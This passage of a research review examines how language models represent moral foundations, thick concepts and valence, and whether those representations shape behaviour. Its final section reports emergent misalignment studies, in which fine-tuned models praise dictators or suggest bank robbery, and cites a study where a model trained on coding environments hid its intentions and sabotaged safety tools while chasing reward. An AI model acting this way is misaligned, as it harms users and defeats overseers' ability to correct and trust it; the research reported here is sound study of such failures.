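The average over all k directions is the same, and it equals the share of their total squared length that lies along the sum. When c is positive, no other direction has a larger share, so the first principal component lies along the sum. With k = 6 and c = 0.26, the share is (1 + 5 × 0.26) / 6, or about 0.38, which is the value Reblitz-Richardson observed.

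The comparison with non-moral concepts is also less decisive than the difference between 0.013 and 0.26 suggests. There is little reason to expect tense and topic to have much in common, whereas the six foundations all belong to one domain. A closer comparison would use six branches of a single non-moral domain, such as six sports or six trades. If those also averaged about 0.26, the shared component would show only that related subjects have related directions. Reblitz-Richardson notes that there was also no control for emotional tone.

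### The two predicted clusters

A more specific test of moral foundations theory is whether the directions fall into the two clusters. At layer 7, Reblitz-Richardson found a mean cosine of 0.265 for the six pairs of directions within clusters and 0.260 for the nine pairs between clusters, a difference of 0.005.

To see whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, one can calculate it for every way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are 20 ways to choose three foundations but only ten distinct divisions, because choosing care, fairness and liberty gives the same division as choosing loyalty, authority and sanctity. The p-value is the fraction of divisions with a difference at least as large as the predicted division's. Even if the predicted division had the largest difference, p would be 1/10, or 0.10, so the test cannot reach the usual threshold of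 0.05.

The predicted division ranked fourth at layer 7, with a p-value of 0.40, and did no better at any other layer. Based on the published cosines, the best division at layer 7 puts care, fairness and loyalty on one side and liberty, authority and sanctity on the other, with a difference of 0.030. None of the three theories predicts that grouping. The test is too weak to rule out a small effect, but the predicted division's difference of 0.005 gives the theory no support.

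Yu and colleagues compared the foundations in pairs across their 14 models and didn't find the two clusters either. Loyalty and authority were close together in every model. Sanctity stood apart from the other four in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. Reblitz-Richardson's cosines match two of these results. At layer 7, loyalty and authority are the closest pair, and fairness has a cosine of 0.29 with authority and 0.26 with care. Since the two studies used different models, texts and measures, this agreement suggests that the models share some arrangement of the foundations, but not the one the theory predicts.

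A clustering algorithm put care and sanctity in the same group at 10 of 16 layers, which Reblitz-Richardson describes as the most consistent structure. Perhaps this is because both concern protection, of people from harm and of sacred things from degradation. However, their directions are not especially close, with a cosine of 0.23 at layer 7 and 0.20 at the last layer, both below the average. They also have the lowest average cosines with the other foundations, so the algorithm may group them because neither is close to the rest.

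Reblitz-Richardson also had algorithms group the moral sentences by their activations in the 7-billion-parameter model, without using the foundation labels. The best match between these groups and the foundations scored 0.03, on a scale where chance scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. A probe can find the foundations when given the labels, but they aren't the main way the activations differ.

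### Early training and moral dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis on 37 copies of OLMo-2 1B saved during early training and published by its developer, Ai2. Before training, the mean cosine was 0.06 and the probes' accuracy was at chance. After 1,000 steps, the cosine was 0.18 and accuracy was 73%. By step 5,000, these had risen to 0.34 and 97%. The cosine then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, while accuracy barely changed.

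The shared component formed within the first few thousand steps, and the foundations then became slightly more distinct. A harm theorist might see this as a common core that later divides into topics, but a network that first learned which words are emotionally charged and only later learned finer distinctions could produce the same pattern.

Reblitz-Richardson also examined 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would prolong the patient's agony. A probe for each kind of dilemma gives a direction d of length 1. The directions for the two foundations in conflict define a plane, and the squared length of d's projection onto that plane is the fraction of d that the two foundations account for. This fraction would be 1 if a care–authority dilemma were only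 a mixture of care and authority.

When each dilemma type was measured at its best layer, an average of 0.118 of its direction lay in the plane defined by the two foundations involved. The average was 0.044 for planes defined by two unrelated foundations and about 0.001 for random directions. The network's representation of a dilemma therefore draws on the two foundations involved, but about 88% of the direction lies outside their plane. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself" and not a judgment that has already settled the conflict.

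A simpler explanation for much of the remainder is a difference in style, since the dilemmas are short narratives and the single-foundation examples are plain statements. When Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction that lies in the space of the six foundations, the dilemmas grouped with the foundations they involve. Noise also contributes. Re-estimating a foundation's direction from a resample of the same sentences gives a cosine of only about 0.8 with the original, so even a perfect mixture would score well below 1.

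### Comparisons with human brains

Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, compared several mid-sized models with people. They could decode the moral foundations from the models' activations, most accurately in the middle layers. They then used representational similarity analysis, in which researchers list how similarly each system represents every pair of items and compare the lists. This method doesn't require matching individual neurons to individual activations in a model. The middle layers matched the posterior cingulate cortex, a region near the back of the brain's midline, best. Activations from the same layers also predicted how wrong people judged acts to be.

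Karami and colleagues report a hierarchy among the foundations that they consider consistent with moral foundations theory. This finding is hard to reconcile with the results above. They also found separate dimensions for individual foundations and for higher-order groupings. They used partial least squares, which finds dimensions of the activations that vary together with a second set of variables. This method can find a dimension for a grouping even if the grouping accounts for little of the overall variation, so their result and Reblitz-Richardson's failure to recover the foundations without labels could both be correct.

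The match with the brain may not be specific to morality. A language model's activations can predict brain responses to many kinds of text, as *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* explains. Two descriptions of betrayal share vocabulary, characters and subject matter, which both a brain and a language model would register. In an earlier study, *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, researchers trained models further on moral examples, brain recordings of people making moral judgments, or both, but the models' match with brain activity didn't improve significantly. If the match depended mainly on moral content, some improvement would have been likely.

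### Does separability support pluralism?

Separating labelled categories is easy in thousands of dimensions. In 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can split any 64 points in general position into any two groups, so a probe could have fitted Reblitz-Richardson's 64 training sentences for a foundation even with random labels. To succeed on new sentences, a probe needs a consistent difference between the categories, but a difference in subject matter is enough.

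A writer who judges every act solely by the harm it does would still describe burns, insults and thefts in different words. A network trained on those descriptions would very likely form a separate direction for each, and the directions would probably share a component because all the passages are about harm. Reblitz-Richardson calls this pattern integration, and here it would come from a purely harm-based morality.

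Separate representations also don't establish separate foundations. Yu and colleagues found one feature for bullying and another for compassion, both under care. If separate representations were enough, care would be at least two foundations, and finer labels would produce dozens. The results still give pluralists some support, since a single representation shared by all the foundations would have counted against them. But a harm-based theory is compatible with separate directions as long as it allows people to distinguish kinds of harm, which Gray's version does.

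The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt them from 30 of the psychologists' scenes and compared them with the originals in the 7-billion-parameter model. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty), while directions for different foundations within the original dataset, found by the same method, had a mean cosine of 0.41. Five scenes per foundation give noisy estimates, which explains some of this gap, but the result still weakens the case for treating either authority direction as the model's representation of authority.

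Pluralists can reply that their theory never required complete separation, so they should expect a shared component with distinct directions. Yu and colleagues cite questionnaire research that finds several correlated moral dimensions. In a brain imaging study described by UC Santa Barbara, 64 people rated moral violations and breaches of convention while in a scanner. Activity in some regions, including the posterior cingulate, distinguished moral from non-moral cases, but finer patterns of activity differed by foundation.

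They can also reply that the categories are not arbitrary. In Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017), physical and psychological harms produced similar patterns in one brain region, the precuneus, while purity violations converged in another. A difference in topic alone would not explain why two quite different kinds of harm produced similar patterns. But purity also split into violations involving disease and violations involving sex. That split fits the view of Gray and colleagues, whose review of the research counted about nine different meanings of "purity". They regard purity as a loose collection of themes rather than a single mechanism.

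The results from language models do not clearly support this criticism of purity. The sanctity direction was the most stable of the six under resampling, whereas it should shift with the examples if sanctity were a loose collection. However, the differences were small, and the model-written sentences may be more uniform than the acts that psychologists have studied as purity.

### A test on which the theories disagree

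The theories differ most clearly on acts without an obvious victim, such as a morgue worker eating pizza off a corpse. According to moral foundations theory, people can condemn this because it is degrading, whether or not anybody suffers. According to the dyadic theory, they condemn it because they perceive harm, perhaps to the family or to the dead person.

Researchers could ask people to rate many acts under every foundation for both perceived harm and wrongness. They would then find a direction v, of length 1, that tracks perceived harm in a model's activations, and remove it while the model judges how wrong new acts are:

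h′ = h − (h·v)v

If perceived harm underlies all moral judgment, and the model has learned this from people, removing v should weaken its judgments of corpse desecration about as much as its judgments of an assault that people rate as equally harmful. If sanctity is an independent concern, as pluralists hold, removing v should weaken the judgments of assault much more than those of desecration, and removing a sanctity direction should do the reverse. The direction v would have to come from ratings of perceived harm, because descriptions of injury alone would miss harms such as a soul kept from the afterlife. Removing random directions and a direction for general unpleasantness would serve as controls.

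Psychologists have applied similar reasoning to people. *The Interplay Between Absolute Language and Moral Reasoning* examined how absolute language affects people's endorsement of the foundations. The effect depended on a measure of rule-based reasoning that mostly concerns harm. When the foundations were considered separately, this was true only for the individualizing ones. If harm lay behind every foundation, the measure should have mattered for the binding ones too. This argument holds only if the measure captures harm in the broad sense. *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* examines whether intent matters equally for harm and purity, since separate mental systems could treat an accident differently. One could test a language model in the same way by changing only whether the act was deliberate.

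Testing morality-as-cooperation would require new scenes about property, bravery and family duty. Finding a direction for each of the theory's seven domains would be open to the same objection as before. A more informative result would be that removing the direction for reciprocity weakens judgments about unreturned favours but leaves judgments about theft largely unchanged.

### Human minds or human text?

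All of these experiments measure what a model has learned from writing, and what people write about morality may not reflect how they reach their judgments. Gray and colleagues, for example, accept that purity is important in moral rhetoric but find no good evidence for a distinct mental mechanism behind it. Because a language model learns from rhetoric, it would form a direction for purity whether Gray or the moral foundations theorists are right about the mind.

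Yu and colleagues note that in questionnaire studies, the relations between the foundations vary considerably across societies, and that the split into individualizing and binding foundations may be partly a product of Western samples. If people don't consistently show these two clusters, we can infer little about moral foundations theory in general from their absence in a model. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* describes the evidence for five foundations in people as mixed, although it treats the differences between harm, fairness and loyalty as important.

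In an appendix, Yu and colleagues say that the arrangement of their directions isn't a direct test of moral foundations theory as an account of the human mind. They suggest that fairness, loyalty and authority may lie close together because training rewards compliance. Both points are hard to reconcile with their main conclusion that the separate directions support pluralism about human morality.

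The models may be more directly relevant to the claim that the foundations are innate. The models did not evolve to care for offspring or avoid disease, yet after training on text, probes can distinguish the foundations in their activations. Distinct representations can therefore arise without an innate system for each foundation, so finding distinct patterns in an adult's brain isn't enough to show that the person was born with them.

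## Do networks separate the evaluative part of a concept from the descriptive part?

Philosophers call purely evaluative concepts, such as wrong, good and bad, thin. They call concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as cruel, generous and selfish, thick. For example, people who call an act wrong criticise it but barely describe it, while people who call it cruel also convey that somebody suffered and that the person responsible was indifferent to the suffering or enjoyed it.

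Philosophers disagree about whether a thick concept such as cruelty consists of a description and a separate evaluation. The question also arises for neural networks, because researchers treat concepts as directions in a network's activations that they can add and subtract. If cruelty does have these two parts, they might be able to remove the evaluation and leave the description intact.

### The dispute over thick concepts

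Separabilists, such as R. M. Hare, Simon Blackburn, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, hold that a concept like "cruel" has distinct descriptive and evaluative parts. On a simple version, "cruel" means roughly "knowingly causes suffering, and is bad for that reason". Inseparabilists hold that it is a single evaluative concept with no such parts. Bernard Williams, who introduced the label "thick" for such concepts in 1985, was an inseparabilist, and philosophers usually count John McDowell as one too.

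Blackburn argues that we need to separate evaluation from description to criticise concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, his example is "cute", applied to adult women. A critic wants to say that a childlike, unthreatening manner doesn't merit admiration, and this seems to require distinguishing the manner from the admiration. Inseparabilists can reply that "cute" still implies something general about a person's manner, and that the critic can object to admiring anyone for that.

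Pekka Väyrynen takes a third position, that speakers convey the evaluation when they use a thick word but that it isn't part of what makes their sentence true. People who see nothing praiseworthy in sexual restraint tend to avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but also "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?". The last two don't assert that she is chaste, so the praise these people object to doesn't seem to be part of what speakers assert with the word. Against this view, "That was cruel, and not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction, which is easy to explain if badness is part of the meaning of "cruel".

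### McDowell's disentangling argument

McDowell's argument against separation has two premises. Applied to "cruel", it runs as follows:

1. If we could disentangle "cruel" into an evaluation and a description that fits all and only the cruel acts, then someone could learn which acts are cruel without understanding the evaluative point of the word.
2. Nobody could learn this, well enough to apply the word to new cases as competent speakers do, without understanding its evaluative point.
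3. Therefore, we can't disentangle "cruel" in this way.

In support of the second premise, McDowell imagines an outsider to a community with a shared moral outlook. The outsider could memorise every act the community has called cruel but wouldn't know which new acts to add to the list. The usual explanation is that evaluative concepts are shapeless, meaning that the things they apply to have no real similarity recognisable in purely descriptive terms. Starving a prisoner, mocking a stammer and telling a dying man that his children have forgotten him may seem alike only to someone who grasps what is bad about them.

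Most replies dispute an assumption behind the first premise, that some purely descriptive phrase applies to exactly the same things as the thick word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption descriptive equivalence, and separabilists don't have to accept it. Elstein and Hurka suggest that calling a distribution "distributively just" means that it is good because of certain features of how it distributes things, without specifying those features. An outsider who doesn't know which features make a distribution good can't apply the phrase, yet "good" remains a distinct part of its meaning. In their analysis of courage, the description itself also contains an evaluation, since a courageous person accepts a risk for the sake of goods that outweigh it. Stephan Burton similarly analyses "selfish" as bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself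 first. Brent Kyle treats thick concepts as thin ones with more detail filled in, so that "kind" is roughly "good to someone as an end".

Another reply is that a descriptive pattern could exist even if nobody can state it. People used the word "water" competently for centuries before chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Philosophers' failure to define "cruel" in neutral terms is therefore only limited evidence that cruel acts are shapeless, and a trained classifier might find a pattern they missed.

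### Three tests and a toy network

The most direct test of shapelessness would give a classifier only the information available to McDowell's outsider. People would answer factual questions about hundreds of acts, such as who was hurt, whether the agent expected it and whether the victim had agreed. Researchers would train the classifier on acts from some areas of life, such as the treatment of animals and children, and test it on acts from others, such as offices and online games. Only the results on the new areas would count, because a flexible classifier can fit familiar cases without finding any real similarity among them. A second classifier would also receive a rating of how bad each act was. If the second classifier did no better than the first on the new areas, shapelessness would look doubtful. The questions would need careful wording, because an answer such as "the victim suffered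 needlessly" already contains an evaluation.

One way to test a language model is to remove a valence direction, along which the model represents how good or bad things are, and then check whether a probe can still identify cruel acts. Suppose a toy layer has two numbers, one for how much suffering an act knowingly causes and one for how bad the act is. The valence direction is v = (0, 1), and we remove it with the formula from the previous section, h′ = h − (h·v)v.

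| Act | Cruel? | Activation | Sum | After removing v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taunting a grieving classmate | Yes | (3, 4) | 7 | (3, 0) |
| Setting a climber's broken bone without anaesthetic | No | (5, −1) | 4 | (5, 0) |
| Copying an exam answer | No | (0, 3) | 3 | (0, 0) |

A probe that adds the two numbers and uses a cut-off of 5 classifies all three acts correctly. After the removal, the old cut-off may no longer suit the altered activations, so the researchers should train a new probe. But no linear probe can succeed, because the taunting now lies between the two acts that aren't cruel.

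In this network, description alone doesn't determine which acts are cruel, as McDowell would expect. But the network represents the description and the evaluation as separate numbers, which fits Elstein and Hurka's view. A failure after the removal would therefore be evidence against descriptive equivalence but not against separability.

The result also depends on what else the network represents. The network might also have a third number for how much the act benefits the person who suffers, with values of 0, 6 and 0. A new probe that subtracts this benefit from the suffering would then give 3, −1 and 0, and a cut-off of 2 would work without using any evaluation.

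The researchers could also remove too much. If they had built v from painful and pleasant events, it might be (0.6, 0.8) in the two-number network. The component of the taunting, (3, 4), along v is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and removing it leaves (3, 4) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0). This would remove the information about suffering as well as the evaluation.

A third test would compare words with similar descriptions and opposite evaluations, such as "thrifty" and "stingy" or "confident" and "arrogant". If evaluation is a common component, subtracting the activation for "thrifty" from that for "stingy" should give roughly the same direction as subtracting "confident" from "arrogant". Different directions would be harder to interpret, because the paired words may also differ in description (stingy people may spend less than thrifty ones), and some separabilists think that each thick word conveys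 its own way of being good or bad.

### What happens when researchers remove valence

Language models have directions of roughly the kind these tests require. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for one using 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives from made-up film reviews. Five methods produced similar directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. Removing the direction while a model classified real reviews eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. If guessing gives 50%, for example, a model with 90% accuracy would fall to about 60%. Nearly half of the loss came from removing the direction at commas alone, where the model apparently stores a summary of the preceding clause. Removing valence only from words like "cruel" would therefore leave much of it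 in place.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) adds a comparison with random directions. Removing its valence direction lowered the accuracy of reading sentiment from Qwen3-8B by 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions of the same size lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points in any of three models. Both studies show that a valence direction matters for judging sentiment, but neither tested whether the model could still tell what a passage described.

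Removing valence from a model would probably alter descriptive concepts such as "soft" as well as evaluative ones such as "beautiful", because the two partly share a direction. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from pairs of opposites such as soft and hard or beautiful and ugly. They compared the positions of 360 words along these directions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. In both the survey and the models, the dimension that accounted for the most variation ran roughly from good to bad. The first three dimensions together accounted for over 45% of the variation among the 32 directions in a small Llama model and over 33% in a large one, compared with about 9% if all the directions had been at right angles.

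The overlap also affects what models output. For example, steering the word "piano" towards "beautiful" would tend to make the model call it soft. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the size of such side effects correlated with the cosine between the two directions. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), an earlier study of word embeddings, reported side effects averaging about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

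The experiment closest to the comparison of "thrifty" and "stingy" used political language. In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied pairs such as "estate tax" and "death tax", which name the same tax but suggest opposite politics. They trained a network to divide each term's list of numbers into two new lists, one for what the term refers to and one for its partisan associations. In the version trained on partisan news, 10 of 11 pairs moved closer together in the first list and 10 of 11 moved apart in the second.

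This is concept erasure, the attempt to remove all information about a concept from a representation, and it is hard to do completely. When Webson and colleagues trained the division against a simple probe, a deeper probe could still recover the partisan associations as well as if nothing had been removed, so they used deeper probes throughout. The process also seems to have removed some useful information. In a small search test with ten queries, the share of relevant results fell from 78% with the original word lists to 37% with the lists meant to keep only what the words refer to. Partisan association also isn't the same as evaluation, and many thick words have no neutral counterpart that refers to exactly the same thing.

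### Is a moral direction only a valence direction?

Most wrongs in moral datasets are unpleasant to read about, and most good deeds are pleasant. A direction that separates betrayal from ordinary conduct might therefore track unpleasantness. Neither Yu and colleagues' word-based check nor Reblitz-Richardson's comparison with non-moral concepts rules this out.

Valence is also broader than evaluation in the philosophers' sense. *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* (Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, 2023) points out that a standard sentiment dictionary scores "honest" and "sunny" the same, at 0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1, and "rude" and "moldy" the same, at −0.71. Sunshine is pleasant, but people who call a day sunny aren't normally praising it. To find a better marker, Reuter and colleagues counted how often people put "truly" or "really" before each of 45 adjectives in a large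 collection of American English, on the theory that "truly honest" is natural and "truly sunny" isn't. After they set aside two extreme cases, these frequencies distinguished thick and thin adjectives from the rest with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the larger group.

One of the four mistakes was classing "cruel" as non-evaluative. The significance of this error is unclear, since "cruel" is one of philosophers' clearest examples of a thick word. For work on networks, the pairs with equal sentiment scores may be more useful than the method. A direction built by contrasting words like "honest" with words like "sunny" would be a better candidate for representing evaluation than one built from positive and negative film reviews.

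Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested the valence explanation directly in *Value Entanglement*, after finding that many models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. Their 68 test sentences described 17 acts, each with four levels of grammatical error. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's had a correlation of nearly 0.5. The model rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, on a scale from −10 to 10. Models also tended to give lower values to objects, such as watches, that appeared in sentences about wrongdoing.

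Cho and colleagues tested whether unpleasantness could explain this by writing similar sentences about morally neutral events, from sinking into a hot bath to finding a decomposing rat. They measured how strongly each model's ratings of pleasantness correlated with its ratings of grammar or price. The table gives the correlations for five of the models.

| Model | Morality and grammar | Pleasantness and grammar | Morality and price | Pleasantness and price |
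|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

In all 11 models that Cho and colleagues checked, the confusion with grammar correlated less strongly with pleasantness than with moral content. The correlation with pleasantness was statistically significant in only one model, but it was positive in all of them and roughly half as large on average. Their conclusion that moral content drives this confusion and valence does not is therefore a little too strong. For price, valence alone produces the whole effect in Qwen2.5 7B but almost none of it in OLMo.

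Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated the original sentences, and its ratings of morality and pleasantness were almost perfectly correlated. Cho and colleagues therefore wrote new sentences in which the two varied more independently. For example, a market trader who has sold almost nothing all morning runs after an old man to return an overpayment, while a trader who has sold out by noon keeps the money. The correlation fell to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set. In Qwen2.5 7B, morality still correlated with the grammar ratings (0.30) and the price ratings (0.46) after a statistical adjustment for pleasantness.

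These checks concern the ratings that models give, so they don't show that the moral direction inside a model differs from a valence direction. Cho and colleagues built their moral direction by subtracting the average activation for 48 terrible acts from the average for 48 admirable ones, and those sets surely differ in pleasantness too. They confirmed that the direction was unrelated to the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather, but none of these is likely to be confused with morality.

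Their intervention has a similar limitation. Removing the moral direction had no reliable effect, so they subtracted it twice:

h′ = h − 2(h·v)v

This reverses the moral component instead of deleting it. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings improved too. A complete reversal should have made the moral influence equally strong in the opposite direction, which wouldn't have improved the ratings. The improvement suggests that the reversal only partly took effect, perhaps because the model carries the same information elsewhere. Reversing a valence direction might have improved the ratings just as much.

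A decisive control would vary morality and pleasantness independently, using human ratings of both. Researchers would build a valence direction from non-moral events, such as the bath and the rat, and a moral direction from right and wrong acts matched for pleasantness. They would then remove each direction separately and test the model on new examples of both kinds. If the moral direction is only valence, removing the valence direction should ruin moral judgments of the matched acts. If the two are distinct, removing each should mainly affect its own kind of judgment. Removing random directions should affect neither kind. The matching would be difficult, as the remaining correlation of 0.57 shows, but cases like the honest trader suggest it is possible.

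### What separation in a network would tell us about concepts

Suppose that researchers removed a well-tested evaluative direction v from a model's activations and the model could still identify cruel acts in unfamiliar settings. This would be evidence that the acts people call cruel share a descriptive pattern. It wouldn't show that the concept is made of two parts, because any activation can be written as a component along v plus a remainder, just as any journey can be split into a northward part and an eastward part. It matters whether the remainder is enough to apply the concept, but even if it is, an inseparabilist could say that it captures a pattern that cruel acts share while leaving out part of what "cruel" means.

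If the model failed, the method might be the reason. The network could combine description and evaluation in a way that no single direction captures, or the removal could have damaged the description, as in the toy example. Even a failure that the method didn't cause would count only against descriptive equivalence, which the accounts of Elstein, Hurka, Burton and Kyle don't require.

Väyrynen's view is even harder to test this way. A language model learns to predict text, and what speakers convey affects the next word as much as what their words strictly mean. We should therefore expect valence in the activations for "chaste" whether or not praise is part of its meaning. Negation might help, since on Väyrynen's view "Isolde isn't chaste" still conveys approval of chastity. Tigges and colleagues found that negation usually reversed the sentiment score of a word such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt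 it". But if the score for "chaste" also reversed, researchers would have to determine whether the reversal concerned the model's representation of Isolde or of chastity.

McDowell's second premise also requires only that someone understand an evaluative point, not share it. An anthropologist can learn to apply "lewd" as a community does by imagining its outlook, even while rejecting it. A language model has learned from a vast number of passages in which people condemn, excuse and praise, and it can use patterns in those evaluations to predict where people would write "cruel" without itself disapproving of cruelty. So a model that applies "cruel" correctly to new cases is a counterexample to McDowell only if it does so without relying on those evaluations.

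## Does representing what is good affect what a model does?

A successful fraudster has to know what honest people expect and what they would consider a betrayal. They might predict moral judgments as accurately as anyone else without being moved by them. A language model could likewise apply the word "cruel" correctly without being any less likely to act cruelly.

Steering can shift a model's answers to moral questionnaires, but those answers are still judgments. To find out whether moral representations affect behavior, researchers have to look at what models choose and do.

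### From abstract values to particular choices

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's abstract representation of a value carries over to particular decisions. They studied ten values, including equality, integrity, curiosity and rest, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value they assembled 800 short abstract passages, half of them about the value. GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value, and the researchers trained linear probes to predict these scores from the models' activations.

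They then applied the probes to stories about particular events and to the reasoning that models wrote while choosing between two actions. For example, a story about children deciphering a diary they found in an attic should score high for curiosity even if the word never appears. In all six models, the probes scored texts about their own value higher than texts about the other values.

Steering along the probes' directions also changed the models' choices, generally in the expected way. For example, if a story offers a choice between hunting for treasure and going home safely, steering towards curiosity should make a model more likely to choose the treasure. But the same steering had no visible effect on whether a model judged an abstract passage relevant to the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may work as "stable anchors" that resist steering.

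A more mundane explanation is that nearly all the abstract passages were clear-cut, whereas the researchers had removed the most clear-cut stories. If steering adds 1 to the input of the function σ from the earlier section on probes, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73, but one of 0.98 rises only to 0.99. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that clear-cut cases are harder to steer.

A bigger limitation is that the probes measure relevance, not approval. A speech attacking equality would presumably score high because it is highly relevant to equality. Steering may therefore have made one option more prominent without making the model value it more. Still, the study shows that something a model learns from abstract descriptions can influence particular choices, at least in written scenarios.

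### Emergent misalignment

Experiments that retrain a model provide more dramatic evidence. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or gave other malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to other topics is called emergent misalignment.

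*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that the effect isn't specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers produced broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

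The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where a model receives a score for each answer but no examples to imitate. Because a score contains very little information about how to be malicious in general, Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on a representation the model already has.

More realistic training can have similar effects. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic study in which a model trained on real coding environments began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools. But in some cases the effect is easy to prevent or reverse. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each fine-tuning dataset was ordinary chat, and only one of six models became appreciably misaligned. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment of their insecure-code model with fewer than 200 examples of secure code. Correct health advice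 worked nearly as well, so narrow good behaviour can spread too.

### The directions behind the change

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that the misalignment has a common direction. They extracted it from one fine-tuned model and used it to suppress misaligned behaviour in models fine-tuned on different data. Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar directions, which they called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and making things up. They built each one by comparing a model's activations under prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. Shifts along these directions during fine-tuning correlated with changes in the models' behaviour.

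Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by having it play a character. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Six of the other nine features involve sarcasm, satire or similar styles.

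Wang and colleagues chose these features for their effect on misalignment, so it isn't surprising that steering with them worked. What the features respond to is more informative. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern across four models. After fine-tuning, features for sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active, while features for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active.

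Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct each response twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. The words of the response were identical, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions that define a subspace. The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces, on a scale where 1 means that two subspaces coincide.

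Removing a subspace extends the earlier formula for removing one direction. If v₁ to vₖ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another:

h′ = h − (h·v₁)v₁ − … − (h·vₖ)vₖ

Nadaf applied this throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and separately added the subspace to the original model.

| Model | Answers judged misaligned |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
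| Fine-tuned with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| Original model with the persona subspace added, at the highest dose that kept answers coherent | 45.4% |

The effects are large, and the experiments used random controls, which many of the studies in earlier sections lacked. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. It may have prevented the model from representing any bad adviser, including the one it was supposed to imitate. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment. All the results come from one model, and in Nadaf's own runs the insecure code didn't produce more misaligned answers than the code labelled as educational.

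### One scale from good to bad, or many characters?

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that models have a general dimension from good to bad that organises their behaviour. Training on insecure code then moves a model towards the bad end, which makes the rest of its behaviour worse too. Another is that models have learned many characters from fiction, forums and other writing. Insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious or reckless character, so training on it makes the model imitate such a character, which also affects its answers about money or politics.

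A model's representation of goodness directly affects what it does if the single-scale explanation is right. Under the character explanation, a model may represent goodness accurately but use that representation mainly to work out how some character would behave.

Some evidence favours a single scale of goodness. Cho and colleagues found that moral goodness affects models' ratings of grammar and price, which suggests that models mix different kinds of goodness. Wang and colleagues found that all their incorrect-advice datasets produced a similar degree of misalignment, including the mathematics one, whose wrong answers are bad as answers but not immoral. That result has another possible explanation, because a character who deliberately misleads people would also give wrong answers about mathematics.

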